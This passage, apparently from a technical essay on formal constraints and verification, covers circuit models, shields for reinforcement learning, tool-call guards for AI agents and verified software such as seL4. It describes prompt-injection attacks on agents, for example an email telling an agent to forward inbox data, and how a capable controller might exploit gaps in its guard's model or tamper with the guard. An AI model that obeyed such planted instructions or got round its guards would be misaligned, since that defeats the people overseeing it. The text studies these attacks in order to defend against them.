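∀i ∃o. M(i, o)

This means that every input has some permitted output. For Two, given any input i, let w(0) and o(0) be False, and let w(t+1) = ¬i(t) and o(t+1) = ¬w(t) for every t. These signals satisfy both inverters, so the theorem holds. For Short, no input has a permitted output. For Stuck, an input that is high at moment 0 has none, because w(1) would have to be both True and False.

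Melham also gives a weaker check, ∃i ∃o. M(i, o), which requires only that some combination of signals is possible. This detects Short but misses Stuck, because Stuck allows an input that is always low. The stronger check requires every external wire to be either an input or an output, so it can't be used for a device with wires that can be both. Melham noted in 1990 that most published proofs included neither check, because the models were simple enough that readers could see they were consistent.

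A power source and a ground are each consistent alone but contradict each other when connected to the same wire, so checking the components separately is not enough. A contradiction can also come from the model rather than the circuit. For example, engineers build oscillators by connecting three inverters in a ring, but a model of the ring without delay gives x = ¬¬¬x, which is impossible. If each inverter has one unit of delay, the model gives x(t+3) = ¬x(t), which is true of a signal that is high for three moments, low for three, and so on.

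Even the stronger check can accept an impossible device. The formula ∀t. o(t) = i(t+1) gives every input signal an output signal, but a device that satisfied it would have to output each value before receiving it. To rule this out, we can require a function that computes the output at each moment from the inputs up to that moment. The signals chosen for Two provide such a function. Church asked in 1957 how to find one for a given specification, a question now known as Church's synthesis problem.

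Another option is to choose a model in which contradictions cannot arise. Warren Hunt verified a microprocessor, the FM8501, by describing each device as a function from inputs to outputs, which guaranteed an output for every input. Transistors with two-way wires are hard to describe this way. Glynn Winskel's *Models and logic of MOS circuits* accounts for signal strengths, but describes difficulties in extending the treatment from steady inputs to changing ones. Paulson judges that Gordon's simple models have held up well, while more elaborate ones have not been widely adopted. Designers use other tools for what the simple models omit, such as overheating and the number of inputs that one output can drive.

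### Constraints in specification languages

LOTOS, an international standard language for specifying distributed systems, also builds on Milner's work. A LOTOS specification consists of processes that share events, and a shared event can occur only when all the processes that share it are ready for it. Vissers, Scollo and colleagues (1991), in *Specification styles in distributed systems design and verification*, distinguish four styles of using the language:

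- Monolithic: list the possible sequences of observable events.
- State-oriented: say how events depend on an explicit state and change it.
- Resource-oriented: divide the system into internal parts that communicate.
- Constraint-oriented: describe only observable events, as in the monolithic style, but divide the conditions on them among parallel processes.

The running example is a service that carries questions to somebody who answers them. In the constraint-oriented style, one process might require the person asking to wait for an answer before asking again. A second might require the person answering to have received a question, and a third might require the service to deliver only questions and answers that somebody has sent.

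If one process requires a question to come first and another requires an answer to come first, neither event can happen and the system is deadlocked. A deadlocked system satisfies any safety property that its initial state satisfies, because it never leaves that state. Vissers and colleagues compare designs by a stricter standard, weak bisimulation equivalence. Roughly, each description must be able to match the other's observable events step by step, ignoring internal events. A design that deadlocks at the start is not equivalent to any specification that allows a first question.

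Zave and Jackson, in *Conjunction as Composition* (1993), wanted to combine partial specifications written in different languages, so that each part could use the notation that suited it. They translate every part into first-order predicate logic and take the conjunction. One example is a fluorescent light that can be off, warming up or on. A diagram of its three states translates into conditions such as these:

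- The light is off at the start.
- If somebody presses the button while the light is on, it goes off.
- The light cannot finish warming up while it is off.
- Events other than pressing the button and finishing warming up leave the light as it was.

These conditions also have nonstandard models, but Zave and Jackson simply state that they intend only the standard ones, since the others will not arise in software development.

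A set of specifications is called consistent if something satisfies all of them, which corresponds to the weaker of the two checks for circuits. Suppose we add the condition that the light never warms up. Pressing the button while the light is off makes it start warming up, so the only histories left are those in which nobody ever presses the button. The specifications are still consistent, but nobody could build a light that meets them and has a working button.

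### Programming with constraints

While a constraint program runs, a solver looks for values that satisfy the constraints. An early example is Ivan Sutherland's drawing program Sketchpad, from 1963. The user could require two lines to be parallel, and the program adjusted the drawing to make them parallel.

Constraint logic programming, which Joxan Jaffar and Jean-Louis Lassez introduced in 1987, combines a constraint solver with a language like Prolog. The program collects constraints as it applies its rules. For example, the solver finds x = 6 and y = 4 from x + y = 10 and x − y = 2. The result can also be a range, such as 10 ≤ x ≤ 20. If the constraints contradict each other, the program goes back and tries a different rule.

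In concurrent constraint programming, which Vijay Saraswat developed in the late 1980s, several processes share a store of constraints. A process can "tell" the store a new constraint, or "ask" whether the store implies a condition and wait until it does. If one process tells x ≥ 5, a process that asks x > 3 can continue, while one that asks x = 5 has to wait. The store is a conjunction, and an existential quantifier hides local variables, as in Gordon's circuits. The same failure can therefore occur. If another process tells x < 2, the store becomes contradictory and implies every condition, so all waiting processes continue. Some versions prevent this by testing each new constraint for consistency before adding it.

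David Harel, Assaf Marron and Gera Weiss took a different approach around 2010 with behavioural programming, in which a program consists of threads that each cover one aspect of the required behaviour. At every step, each thread declares which events it requests, which it waits for and which it blocks, and the system picks an event that at least one thread requests and none blocks. In their standard example, one thread requests hot water three times and another requests cold water three times. A third thread makes the two alternate by blocking whichever kind of water was added last, and the programmer can add this thread without editing the others. Events that no thread requests do not happen, whereas pure constraints permit anything they don't exclude.

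Object-constraint languages add constraints to ordinary object-oriented programs. Felgentreff, Millstein and colleagues (2015), in *Checks and Balances*, discuss one family of them, Babelsberg, which extends JavaScript, Ruby and Smalltalk. Their example is a bank account with three constraints:

- The balance is at least the minimum that the savings plan requires.
- The daily interest is the balance times 0.01, divided by 365.
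- The daily interest is at most 10 euros.

The programmer marks the minimum as read-only in the first constraint so that the solver can't satisfy the constraint by lowering the minimum. The second and third constraints conflict once the balance exceeds 365,000 euros. The programmer has given the second a lower priority, so the solver drops it and keeps the limit set by the third. If two compulsory constraints conflict, the program reports an error.

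Earlier versions of Babelsberg could satisfy the first constraint in ways nobody intended. If the account object had no field called "balance", the solver could add one with a suitable value. The solver could also make the variable acc refer to a different account with enough money in it.

Felgentreff and colleagues therefore restrict the solver. A new constraint cannot add or remove fields, or change which object a variable refers to. A programmer can require that two variables always refer to the same object only if they already do. Otherwise the solver would have to choose between the two objects or pick a third. If the program later assigns a new object to one variable, the only solution is to assign it to the other as well.

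### What no constraint mentions

A specification permits any behaviour that its constraints do not rule out. If we delete the last condition for the fluorescent light, the specification allows the light to come on when the doorbell rings, because no other condition covers the doorbell's effect on the light. AI researchers use the term "frame problem" for the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged.

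Leaving a condition out can also be useful. Zave and Jackson imagine combining a company's records of employees with a tax authority's records of taxpayers. A strict type system might treat the two groups as having no members in common. In their translation, the groups may overlap because no condition rules this out.

Similarly, Delay says nothing about the output at moments 0 and 1, when no input has had time to arrive. Formulas can settle such cases by accident. Melham and Norrish specify a device that repeats its input four cycles later as

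∀t. dataout(t) = datain(t − 4)

In HOL, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so the formula dataout(t) = datain(t-4) requires the output at moments 0 to 3 to equal datain(0). Melham and Norrish consider it an advantage that the formula specifies the output in the first few cycles. But the device would have to output the bit that arrives at moment 0 immediately, which a plain chain of four one-cycle delays cannot do. Writing dataout(t+4) = datain(t) instead leaves the first four outputs unspecified.

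Conditions missing from a specification are harder to notice when correctness means only that the design implies the specification. As Melham explains, a proof of equivalence fails if the specification allows something that the design does not, and the failure may alert the engineer to a missing condition. A proof of implication still succeeds in that case. No proof can show that a specification covers everything that matters to the people who wrote it, and for AI systems it may be unclear how to write some of the conditions.

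The bank account still has such a gap despite all the restrictions on the solver. If the balance is 50 euros when the program first requires a minimum of 100, the solver raises it to at least 100, because no constraint requires the added money to come from somewhere. The tank's specification also has a gap, because it requires only a level between 0 and 10. A tank at level 3 with its pump and outlet both blocked meets this requirement forever without supplying any water.

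## Can constraints be enforced on a controller that is not understood?

Suppose an engineer replaces the tank's switch with a large neural network that decides at every step how much water to add or remove. Nobody can predict in general what the network will do, but the engineer can put a guard between the network and the valves. The guard checks each action the network proposes and carries out a fallback action if the check fails. A short theorem gives conditions under which the guarded tank is safe whatever the network proposes.

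### The guard theorem

Let Next(s, a, s′) mean that action a can take the machine from state s to state s′. Let Ok(s, a) be the guard's check, and fb(s) the fallback action in state s. Let π be the controller's policy, so that the controller proposes action π(s) in state s. The guarded machine performs

Act(π, s) = π(s) if Ok(s, π(s)), and fb(s) otherwise

The theorem has three premises:

- Start: ∀s. Init(s) → Safe(s)
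- Permitted actions: ∀s ∀a ∀s′. (Safe(s) ∧ Ok(s, a) ∧ Next(s, a, s′)) → Safe(s′)
- Fallback: ∀s ∀s′. (Safe(s) ∧ Next(s, fb(s), s′)) → Safe(s′)

The conclusion is that every run of the guarded machine stays safe, for every controller:

∀π ∀r. (Init(r(0)) ∧ ∀t. Next(r(t), Act(π, r(t)), r(t+1))) → ∀t. Safe(r(t))

The proof is by induction on t. The state r(0) is safe by the start premise. Suppose r(t) is safe. If the controller's proposal passes the check, the machine performs it, and r(t+1) is safe by the premise on permitted actions. If the proposal fails, the machine performs the fallback, and r(t+1) is safe by the fallback premise. So Safe is an invariant of the guarded machine.

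Since π stands for a function, the conclusion is a higher-order formula. The proof assumes only that π proposes some action, so we don't need to know how the controller works or what its goal is. It may be badly trained or hostile. It may also remember the past or choose at random, because the proof still works if we replace π(s) with an arbitrary sequence of proposals, one for each moment.

The premises don't contain π. They quantify only over states and actions, so a solver can often check them. Higher-order logic is useful for proving the theorem once, with Init, Next, Ok, fb and Safe as variables. After that, each new machine needs only the three first-order checks.

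### The guarded tank

Let the state be the water level x of a tank, which starts at 5 and should stay between 1 and 9. An action a changes the level by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, so the next level is x + a. The guard permits a if 1 ≤ x + a ≤ 9, and the fallback is to hold the level, a = 0. All three premises are true. A controller that always proposes +2 takes the level from 5 to 7 and then to 9. Its next proposal would raise the level to 11, so the guard holds it at 9, then and at every later step.

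Suppose a pipe adds one unit of water per step, so that the next level is x + a + 1. The engineer changes the check to 1 ≤ x + a + 1 ≤ 9 but keeps the old fallback. The premise on permitted actions is still true, but the fallback premise fails at level 9, where holding leads to 10. The same controller soon triggers this failure. It takes the level from 5 to 8, and the guard blocks its next proposal and holds, which raises the level to 9. The guard then blocks and holds again, which raises it to 10.

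The remedy is a new fallback, "remove 1", which cancels the inflow and keeps any safe level unchanged. If the inflow were 3, no fallback would work, because the controller can remove at most 2 units per step. The level would rise by at least 1 each step, so even a tank that starts at level 1 would exceed level 9 within nine steps.

### Computing a shield

Finding a suitable Safe is harder when actions have delayed effects. A car that is still on the road but about to go over a cliff at full speed is in an acceptable state, yet no action can save it. Safe has to exclude such states and any state that unavoidably leads to them.

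*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the controller has some strategy that keeps the run acceptable against every strategy of the environment. This definition quantifies over functions twice, but for a finite model a computer can find the safe states without listing any strategies. It starts with all acceptable states and deletes each one in which every action might lead outside the set. Since this can leave other states without a safe action, the computer repeats the step until nothing changes. Each remaining state has at least one action that is certain to keep the machine in the set. If the guard permits exactly these actions and uses one of them as the fallback, the premises on permitted actions and the fallback are true by construction. The start premise may still fail, in which case no guard can make the machine safe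 in this model.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies this method to systems that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, and calls the guard a shield. One of its examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and people draw off up to 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The combined model of the tank and its rules has 602 states. The shield does not let the learner open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nobody draws any.

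A shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation whatever the learner did next.

In the experiments, computing a shield took at most two seconds. A simulated car that learned to drive round a block without a shield was still hitting walls at the end of training, while a shielded car never hit one and learned faster. In the tank, learners found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In the video game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and the learner's scores stayed about the same. The specifications were simple, and each shield relied on a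 model or simulator that already contained the relevant facts.

When outcomes depend on chance, it may be impossible to guarantee safety. On a slippery cliff edge, for instance, any step might end in a fall. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shields for such cases, which use the lowest achievable probability of eventually reaching a bad state and a threshold set by the user. The calculation assumes the worst possible behaviour from any adversary. The software derives its model of a small grid world automatically and computes the shield once, before training. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites other extensions that cover several learners at once and environments that the learner can only partly observe.

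### Which properties can a monitor enforce?

Many security monitors watch a program's steps and halt it if the next step would break a rule, without a model of what the program will do later. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are properties whose violations can be detected from a finite part of a run.

The monitor observes a single run, so it cannot enforce a requirement that compares runs, such as noninterference. It must reject a bad run after finitely many steps, because otherwise it never acts. It can halt a run only if no continuation would have been acceptable. Together these conditions define a safety property.

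A monitor can sometimes enforce a stricter rule instead of the one we want. The rule "send no messages after reading a file" is a safety property. It prevents the program from leaking the file's contents in later messages, but it also blocks harmless messages.

Some safety properties can't be enforced by halting the program either. If no user may wait more than ten seconds for a resource, a violation can be detected in finite time, but the user's wait continues after the program halts. Halting does work if the limit is ten steps of the program. The tank with an inflow has the same problem as the ten-second limit, since the water keeps rising after the controller stops.

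Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others, as well as halt it. Suppose that every payment to a shop must be followed by a delivery. This isn't a safety property, because a run that has reached only the payment can still satisfy it if a delivery follows. A monitor that can only halt the shop's program can stop it from doing anything other than delivering after a payment, but can't make it deliver. A more powerful monitor holds the payment back, signals to the program that the payment has gone through, and releases both actions when the program orders the delivery, so that only complete transactions are visible from outside.

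Ligatti and colleagues prove that this technique can enforce any "renewal" property, provided that a computer can check it on finite runs and that doing nothing satisfies it. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so is the shop's rule. The rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens is not a renewal property. A program can obey that rule while always having some file open, and then the monitor can never release the actions it has held back.

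The technique also requires actions that can be delayed. A monitor cannot postpone the decision to send an email until the program has read the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent.

### Checking the tool calls of AI agents

AI agents built on language models act through tools, which are programs that send emails, change bookings or delete files. If a guard blocks a tool call, usually nothing changes, so blocking is a natural fallback.

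*Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) proposes that an agent write out its whole plan in a restricted format and that a verifier check the plan before any of it runs. Suppose a user asks for a summary of their inbox, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the summary to an outsider. An agent that chooses its tool calls one at a time may obey. If the agent fixed its plan before reading the emails, the instruction cannot add a call. A misleading tool description could still lead the agent to include the forwarding call in its plan, but the verifier would reject the plan under a rule against emailing inbox data to outside addresses.

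In another of Meijer's examples, an incomplete specification lets a bad plan pass verification. A user asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and the agent plans a single call that deletes every file matching *.txt. The verifier accepts the plan because it satisfies the specification "afterwards, foo.txt and bar.txt do not exist". Meijer's remedy is a frame condition, a clause stating that everything else stays the same. The request needs this clause so that the verifier rejects the bad plan. The tool's description needs one too, so that the verifier can prove that the good plan, which deletes the two files by name, leaves the others alone.

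He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, built a system of this kind. Its rules are first-order formulas about the list of tool calls. For example, an airline's agent must check that a passenger has not already flown before it cancels a reservation:

∀c. Cancel(c) → ∃c′. Check(c′) ∧ c′ comes before c ∧ both concern the same reservation ∧ c′ returned "not flown"

At run time this formula is easy to check, because c and c′ range over a finite list of past calls. Checking a plan in advance is harder, because the proof has to cover every result the tools might return. SOTERIA translates the plan into conditions for the verifier Dafny, which also checks that each call meets the tool's own requirements and that the plan cannot get stuck. If Dafny cannot prove everything, the agent proceeds with the best plan it has, and a monitor checks each call as the agent makes it.

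On 207 tasks with four language models, SOTERIA's agents broke none of the formal rules, while the best earlier methods complied at most 93% of the time. SOTERIA's agents also completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best alternative. He et al. attribute this to the plan, which shows the agent another way to proceed when the monitor blocks a call.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote their guard in the proof assistant Lean. The guard allows a call only if a rule permits it, it meets every applicable requirement, and it breaks no prohibition. The rules may refer to the past with operators such as "once" and "since". They proved that for every policy and every situation, if the guard allows a call, the call satisfies the policy's meaning in temporal logic. The theorem quantifies over policies, which may contain any predicates that policy writers define as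 Lean functions. Lean checks the proof in advance, so the guard doesn't need to prove anything when a call arrives.

They tested the guard on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written policies, using five language models. Without the guard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids. With it, they carried out none and completed 70.9% of tasks instead of 72.7%, which is not a significant difference. On a second benchmark, which attacks agents through malicious instructions, the guard cut the success of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the guard in this test let agents read records but not change them. In telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, legitimate success stayed at about 75% while the success of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

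*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a much simpler method. A language model turns a written policy into rules with a fixed vocabulary, and a program checks them for common defects without a prover or solver. In one case, the policy "authenticate the user before any action" had become a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate users, which would deadlock the agent. The program repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline. With the remaining rules in force, the share of the agent's booking changes and similar calls that violated the airline's policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%.

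Commercial products also use this idea. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), Amazon's cloud service checks each request an agent makes to a tool, and the check runs outside the agent's own code. The service blocks all requests by default, and customers write rules to permit some of them. Customers can write these rules in plain English, which the service translates into a rule language called Cedar. It then uses automated reasoning to check for rules that are too permissive, too strict, or have conditions that can never be true. AWS says this approach can scale only if reasoning about the rules is easier than reasoning about the agent's behaviour.

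The table also includes *interwhen* and two systems that Yu and colleagues describe, FORGE and VeriGuard.

| System | What it checks | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Meijer's proposal | Whole plans | Data-flow queries, or first-order conditions for Z3 or Dafny |
| SOTERIA | Whole plans, then each call | First-order formulas about the list of calls, with Dafny for plans |
| LEANGUARD | Each call | Conditions on the state and the past, with a general proof in Lean |
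| *interwhen* (2026) | Each call | Checks written in Lean, each with a proof that it matches its specification |
| AgentCore Policy | Each call | Cedar, a rule language without loops |
| FORGE | Each call | Datalog, a language of Horn clauses |
| VeriGuard | The policy's code, then each call | Hoare-style contracts, with an automatic verifier for Python |
| NOMOS | Each call | Rules with a fixed vocabulary, without a prover |

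Most of these checks need only first-order logic, and many need only a fragment of it that a computer can always decide. Datalog's recursive rules can follow a chain of dependencies of any length, so they can define reachability, which first-order logic cannot. Higher-order quantifiers are useful mainly in proofs about the guard itself, such as the one for LEANGUARD.

### Omohundro's argument for proved constraints

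In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), Omohundro argued for restricting autonomous systems in this way before such agents existed. He expects systems with widely different goals to seek more resources, because resources help with almost any goal. He proposes proving that a system runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources, shuts down under specified conditions, and improves itself only in ways that preserve these constraints. He writes that we can, in principle, impose such constraints on any system "without regard for its utility function".

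The guard theorem supports that claim, since it holds for every π, but it is a theorem about a model, and the model can be wrong. Suppose the model assumes that one unit flows into the tank per step, and the real inflow stops. At level 1 the guard still permits the controller to remove a unit, because in the model the inflow replaces it, and the level falls to 0. Shields have the same weakness. Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield from a game that the controller wins automatically if the environment does something the model excludes, because the shield only has to work where the model is right.

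One response is to make the model more conservative. If the inflow may be either 0 or 1 at each step, the guard can permit an action only if both results are safe. A suitable fallback is then to hold when the level is from 1 to 8 and remove one unit when it is 9. However, the guard now blocks some harmless actions, such as removing a unit at level 1 while water is flowing in. For an AI system that acts outside a controlled environment, a conservative model would have to cover a large part of the world.

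Omohundro recognised that errors in the model matter more when a system has a reason to break its constraints, because such a system would look for states in which the model does not match reality. He cites a case in which one virtual machine extracted a decryption key from another, supposedly separate one on the same computer through traces in their shared hardware. A capable controller may search for gaps like this, which one acting at random may never find. Omohundro therefore also wants systems whose own goals favour obeying the constraints. He does not think such goals would be enough alone, because a system might understand a constraint differently from the people who wrote it.

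The controller must also be unable to tamper with its guard. Schneider assumes that the program cannot alter the guard's memory and that the guard detects every relevant action. To enforce a rule about sending messages, someone has to find every way the program can send one, including obscure ways. A controller that may replace its own guard needs a further argument. Even a correct guard can fail in a physical machine, for example if a cosmic ray flips a bit in its memory, so Omohundro expects only strict limits on the probability of harm.

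His general fallback is to shut the system down whenever conditions leave specified bounds. This suits a program that only computes, but stopping the controller of a moving car or a tank that is being filled may be dangerous. Blocking a tool call halfway through a task can also do harm. If an agent has cancelled a customer's old flight and the guard then blocks the new booking, the customer is left without a flight.

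Finally, a guard can prevent only the harms covered by its description of states and actions. The guard on the small tank lets the controller alternate between +2 and −2 forever, which keeps the level safe but wears out the valves. Alshiekh and colleagues could limit this wear only because their model also tracks how long ago the valve last changed. Tests of AI agents show similar gaps. NOMOS stopped every payment to an attacker's account in a simulated bank, but in 8 of 288 trials the agent diverted a payment to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy allowed. LEANGUARD checks tool calls but not what an agent writes to the user. In customer-service and travel tasks, attacks that aimed to do harm through the written reply succeeded in 41.0% of cases without the guard and 30.2% with it.

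## What has been verified with higher-order logic, and how far can the proofs be trusted?

Researchers have verified complete operating system kernels and compilers with the methods used for tanks and inverters in earlier sections. A program of that size has too much detail missing from its short specification for one direct proof, so researchers write intermediate descriptions, each more detailed than the last, and prove that each one refines the description before it.

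### Refinement on a small example

One example is a program that decides which of several waiting tasks runs next. In the abstract description, the state is a set of tasks, and a step either adds a task or removes any one task and runs it. In the concrete description, the state is a list of tasks without repeats, and a step either adds a new task to the end or removes the first task and runs it.

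Let R(a, c) mean that the list c contains exactly the members of the set a, and let e record which task a step adds or runs. The concrete description refines the abstract one if every initial list is related to an initial set and

∀a ∀c ∀e ∀c′. (R(a, c) ∧ StepC(c, e, c′)) → ∃a′. StepA(a, e, a′) ∧ R(a′, c′)

Each step of the concrete list version has a matching step in the abstract set version. If the set is {1, 3, 4} and the list is [3, 1, 4], the list version runs task 3 and keeps [1, 4]. The set version may run any of the three tasks. If it also runs task 3, it keeps {1, 4}, and the two states are related again. By induction on time, every run of the list version matches a run of the set version. So if we prove, without reasoning about lists, that the set version never executes a task that nobody added, the same holds for the list version.

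Claims about what may happen do not carry over in this way. In the set version any waiting task may run next, but in the list version only the first one can.

### seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and manages memory, tasks and messages between programs. Researchers at the Australian institute NICTA finished proving its C code correct in 2009, using Isabelle/HOL. *Selene* (2024), a test of language models built from this proof, describes several layers of refinement. At the top is an abstract specification of what each call to the kernel does, which leaves some choices open, such as which ready task runs next. An executable specification then fixes the data structures and algorithms, and the C code comes below that.

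According to *It's Time* (2016), the proofs also cover the binary, the machine code that the processor runs. Nobody had verified the C compiler, so the researchers used automatic solvers to compare the machine code of each function with its C code. The comparison would have failed if a compiler mistake had changed what the kernel does.

*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, lists access control and noninterference among seL4's proved properties. Access control means that a program can change only what its access rights allow. Refinement can destroy some forms of noninterference, as when a programmer settles a choice the specification left open by outputting a secret bit. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) explains that seL4's version survives refinement, so the team could prove it for the abstract specification and transfer it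 to the C code. Because this version is a claim about every pair of runs, it stays true when refinement removes some of them. It does require the abstract specification to leave open no choice that an observer would notice. The noninterference proof took 27,756 lines and about 51 person-months, for 8,830 lines of C.

The correctness proof was much larger. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, and 20 person-years of work, or about half a working day per line of C. *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015) reports only 11 person-years, which excludes the work of building the tools and libraries the team needed.

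*HYDRA* (2017), which describes a security system that runs on the seL4 kernel, lists what the kernel's correctness proof assumes. The kernel's short passages of assembly code and its startup code must be correct, the hardware must work as specified, and the kernel must manage the processor's caches properly. Only trusted devices may write directly to memory, since a faulty network card, for example, could overwrite the kernel. The proof also assumes that nobody can learn secrets by timing the machine.

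### CakeML

CakeML is a programming language based on Standard ML, with a compiler verified in HOL4. The parser finds a correct reading of the program text whenever one exists. The rest of the compiler translates the program through eight intermediate languages into machine code for six kinds of processor. The main theorem is that, for every program the compiler accepts, the machine code does what the definition of CakeML prescribes, except that it may stop early if it runs out of memory.

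That theorem is about a function in HOL, which is a mathematical object and not a file that a computer can run. If the developers had turned it into a file with some other compiler, a mistake in that compiler could have spoiled the result. Instead they had the compiler compile itself inside the logic:

1. A tool called the translator takes a function defined in HOL, writes a CakeML program for it, and proves that the program computes the same function. The developers applied it to the compiler.
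2. They evaluated the compiler function on this program by inference steps in HOL. The result is a theorem of the form "compile(the compiler's program) = these bytes".
3. They applied the main theorem with the compiler's own program as p. It follows that the bytes behave as the compiler function does.

Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a doctored compiler can insert a back door into every compiler built with it, even if the source code is clean. CakeML's binary was not compiled in the usual way, so such an attack would have to corrupt a proof in HOL4 through the ML system that HOL4 runs on. Users also have to trust the models of the six processors and the formal definition of the language.

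### What AI has done to the cost

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which the language model Claude wrote in a project with the company Theorem. Claude started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random inputs to see whether it crashes. It proved that 239 of these programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 MB (Mercer, 2026, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The work took a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives their length as a billion lines.

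The theorems are about compiled programs, which Keles considers a good choice. Compiler bugs then make no difference, and one model of the machine works for every programming language. The model is of a RISC-V processor running a single-threaded program under Linux with a fixed amount of memory. Claude also found and patched bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs do not show that the libraries' answers are right, so a library that always returned a wrong answer without crashing could pass verification.

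In November 2026 Google DeepMind published proofs about a more demanding kind of property. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how AI agents verified the core protections of the messaging service Signal down to machine instructions, in over three million lines of Lean. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (Mercer, 2026) reports four weeks of work and, citing the accompanying paper, about 6.5 million lines. The proofs cover a small test program that uses Signal's library to set up conversations between two people and exchange messages. They show, for instance, that messages stay confidential, given certain assumptions about the underlying cryptography. They do not cover key generation.

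*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes the verification of 16,700 lines of Rust code, some already in use and some experimental, for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library that Windows uses. A tool translates the Rust code into Lean functions, and AI agents prove that the functions agree with published standards. The agents wrote 125,000 lines of proof, at an average cost of a few dollars per line of Rust. Early in the project, one component of one algorithm took about six months. By September 2026, an agent needed about a week to formalise, write and verify a whole new algorithm, and people needed a few days to review it.

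The agents' few dollars per line is far less than the half a working day per line that seL4 took. The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because Rust's type system already excludes most of the memory errors that made seL4's proof laborious, and the price seems not to include the reviewers' time.

This kind of proof can catch bugs such as one that Ho and colleagues found in the code for FrodoKEM, a method of exchanging keys. The function should return 255 if two arrays are equal and 0 if they differ. It combines all the differences between the arrays into one number d from 0 to 65,535, subtracts 1, discards the last 8 binary digits, and returns the last 8 of those that remain. If the arrays are equal, d is 0, the subtraction wraps round to a number whose binary digits are all ones, and the result is 255. But if d is 65,535, subtracting 1 gives 65,534, and the function returns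 255 even though the arrays differ. Discarding 16 digits instead of 8 fixes the bug. The specification is a single line ("255 if a = b, otherwise 0"), and Lean automatically proved that the corrected code satisfies it.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, count about 70,000 separate goals in seL4's proof, or 140,000 including those that the seL4 team revised over the years. At $12.60 per goal, the average price of one existing agent, proving them today would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million. Xu and colleagues' own agent, which works in Isabelle, solved every problem in a set of competition mathematics for an average of 17 cents each. At that price, 70,000 goals would cost about $12,000, but competition problems may not be a good guide to the cost of verifying an operating system. The agent proved 89.2% of a set of goals from program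 verification.

Language models have quickly become better at writing proofs. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert found an early version of Claude Code surprisingly good at proofs, but still had to act as its project manager. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) showed language models failing on a seL4 theorem that people had proved in three steps, and citing lemmas that did not exist. By July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reported that an ordinary coding agent, given a whole lemma, could write the complete proof in Rocq. In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reported that Claude had written a 13-million-line proof of the theorem in Lean in 11 days.

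Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected much of this, and argued that it does not matter if an AI model hallucinates a proof, because the proof checker will reject it. That is true of the steps of a proof, but the checker cannot establish whether the theorem states what people wanted to prove, or whether the machine matches its formal model.

### Where bugs turn up in verified software

The best early evidence comes from Csmith, a program that generates random C programs and compares the results from different compilers. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), by Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues, describes more than 325 bugs that they reported to compiler developers. One of the compilers was CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues had verified in Rocq. Csmith found six cases in which CompCert silently produced wrong code, all in a front end that the proof did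 not cover. It also exposed a gap in the model of the PowerPC processor. The model omitted a 16-bit limit on a number in an instruction, and CompCert sometimes generated a number that did not fit. Csmith found no bugs in the verified middle of CompCert in six years of processor time, although every other compiler had bugs in that part.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found no mistakes in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right and which the proofs covered.

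Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports much the same pattern in two cryptographic libraries, HACL* and libcrux. Over a decade, bugs appeared in wrappers and platform-specific code, while large verified components stayed free of them. Cryspen develops libcrux, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the outside researchers' findings agree with it.

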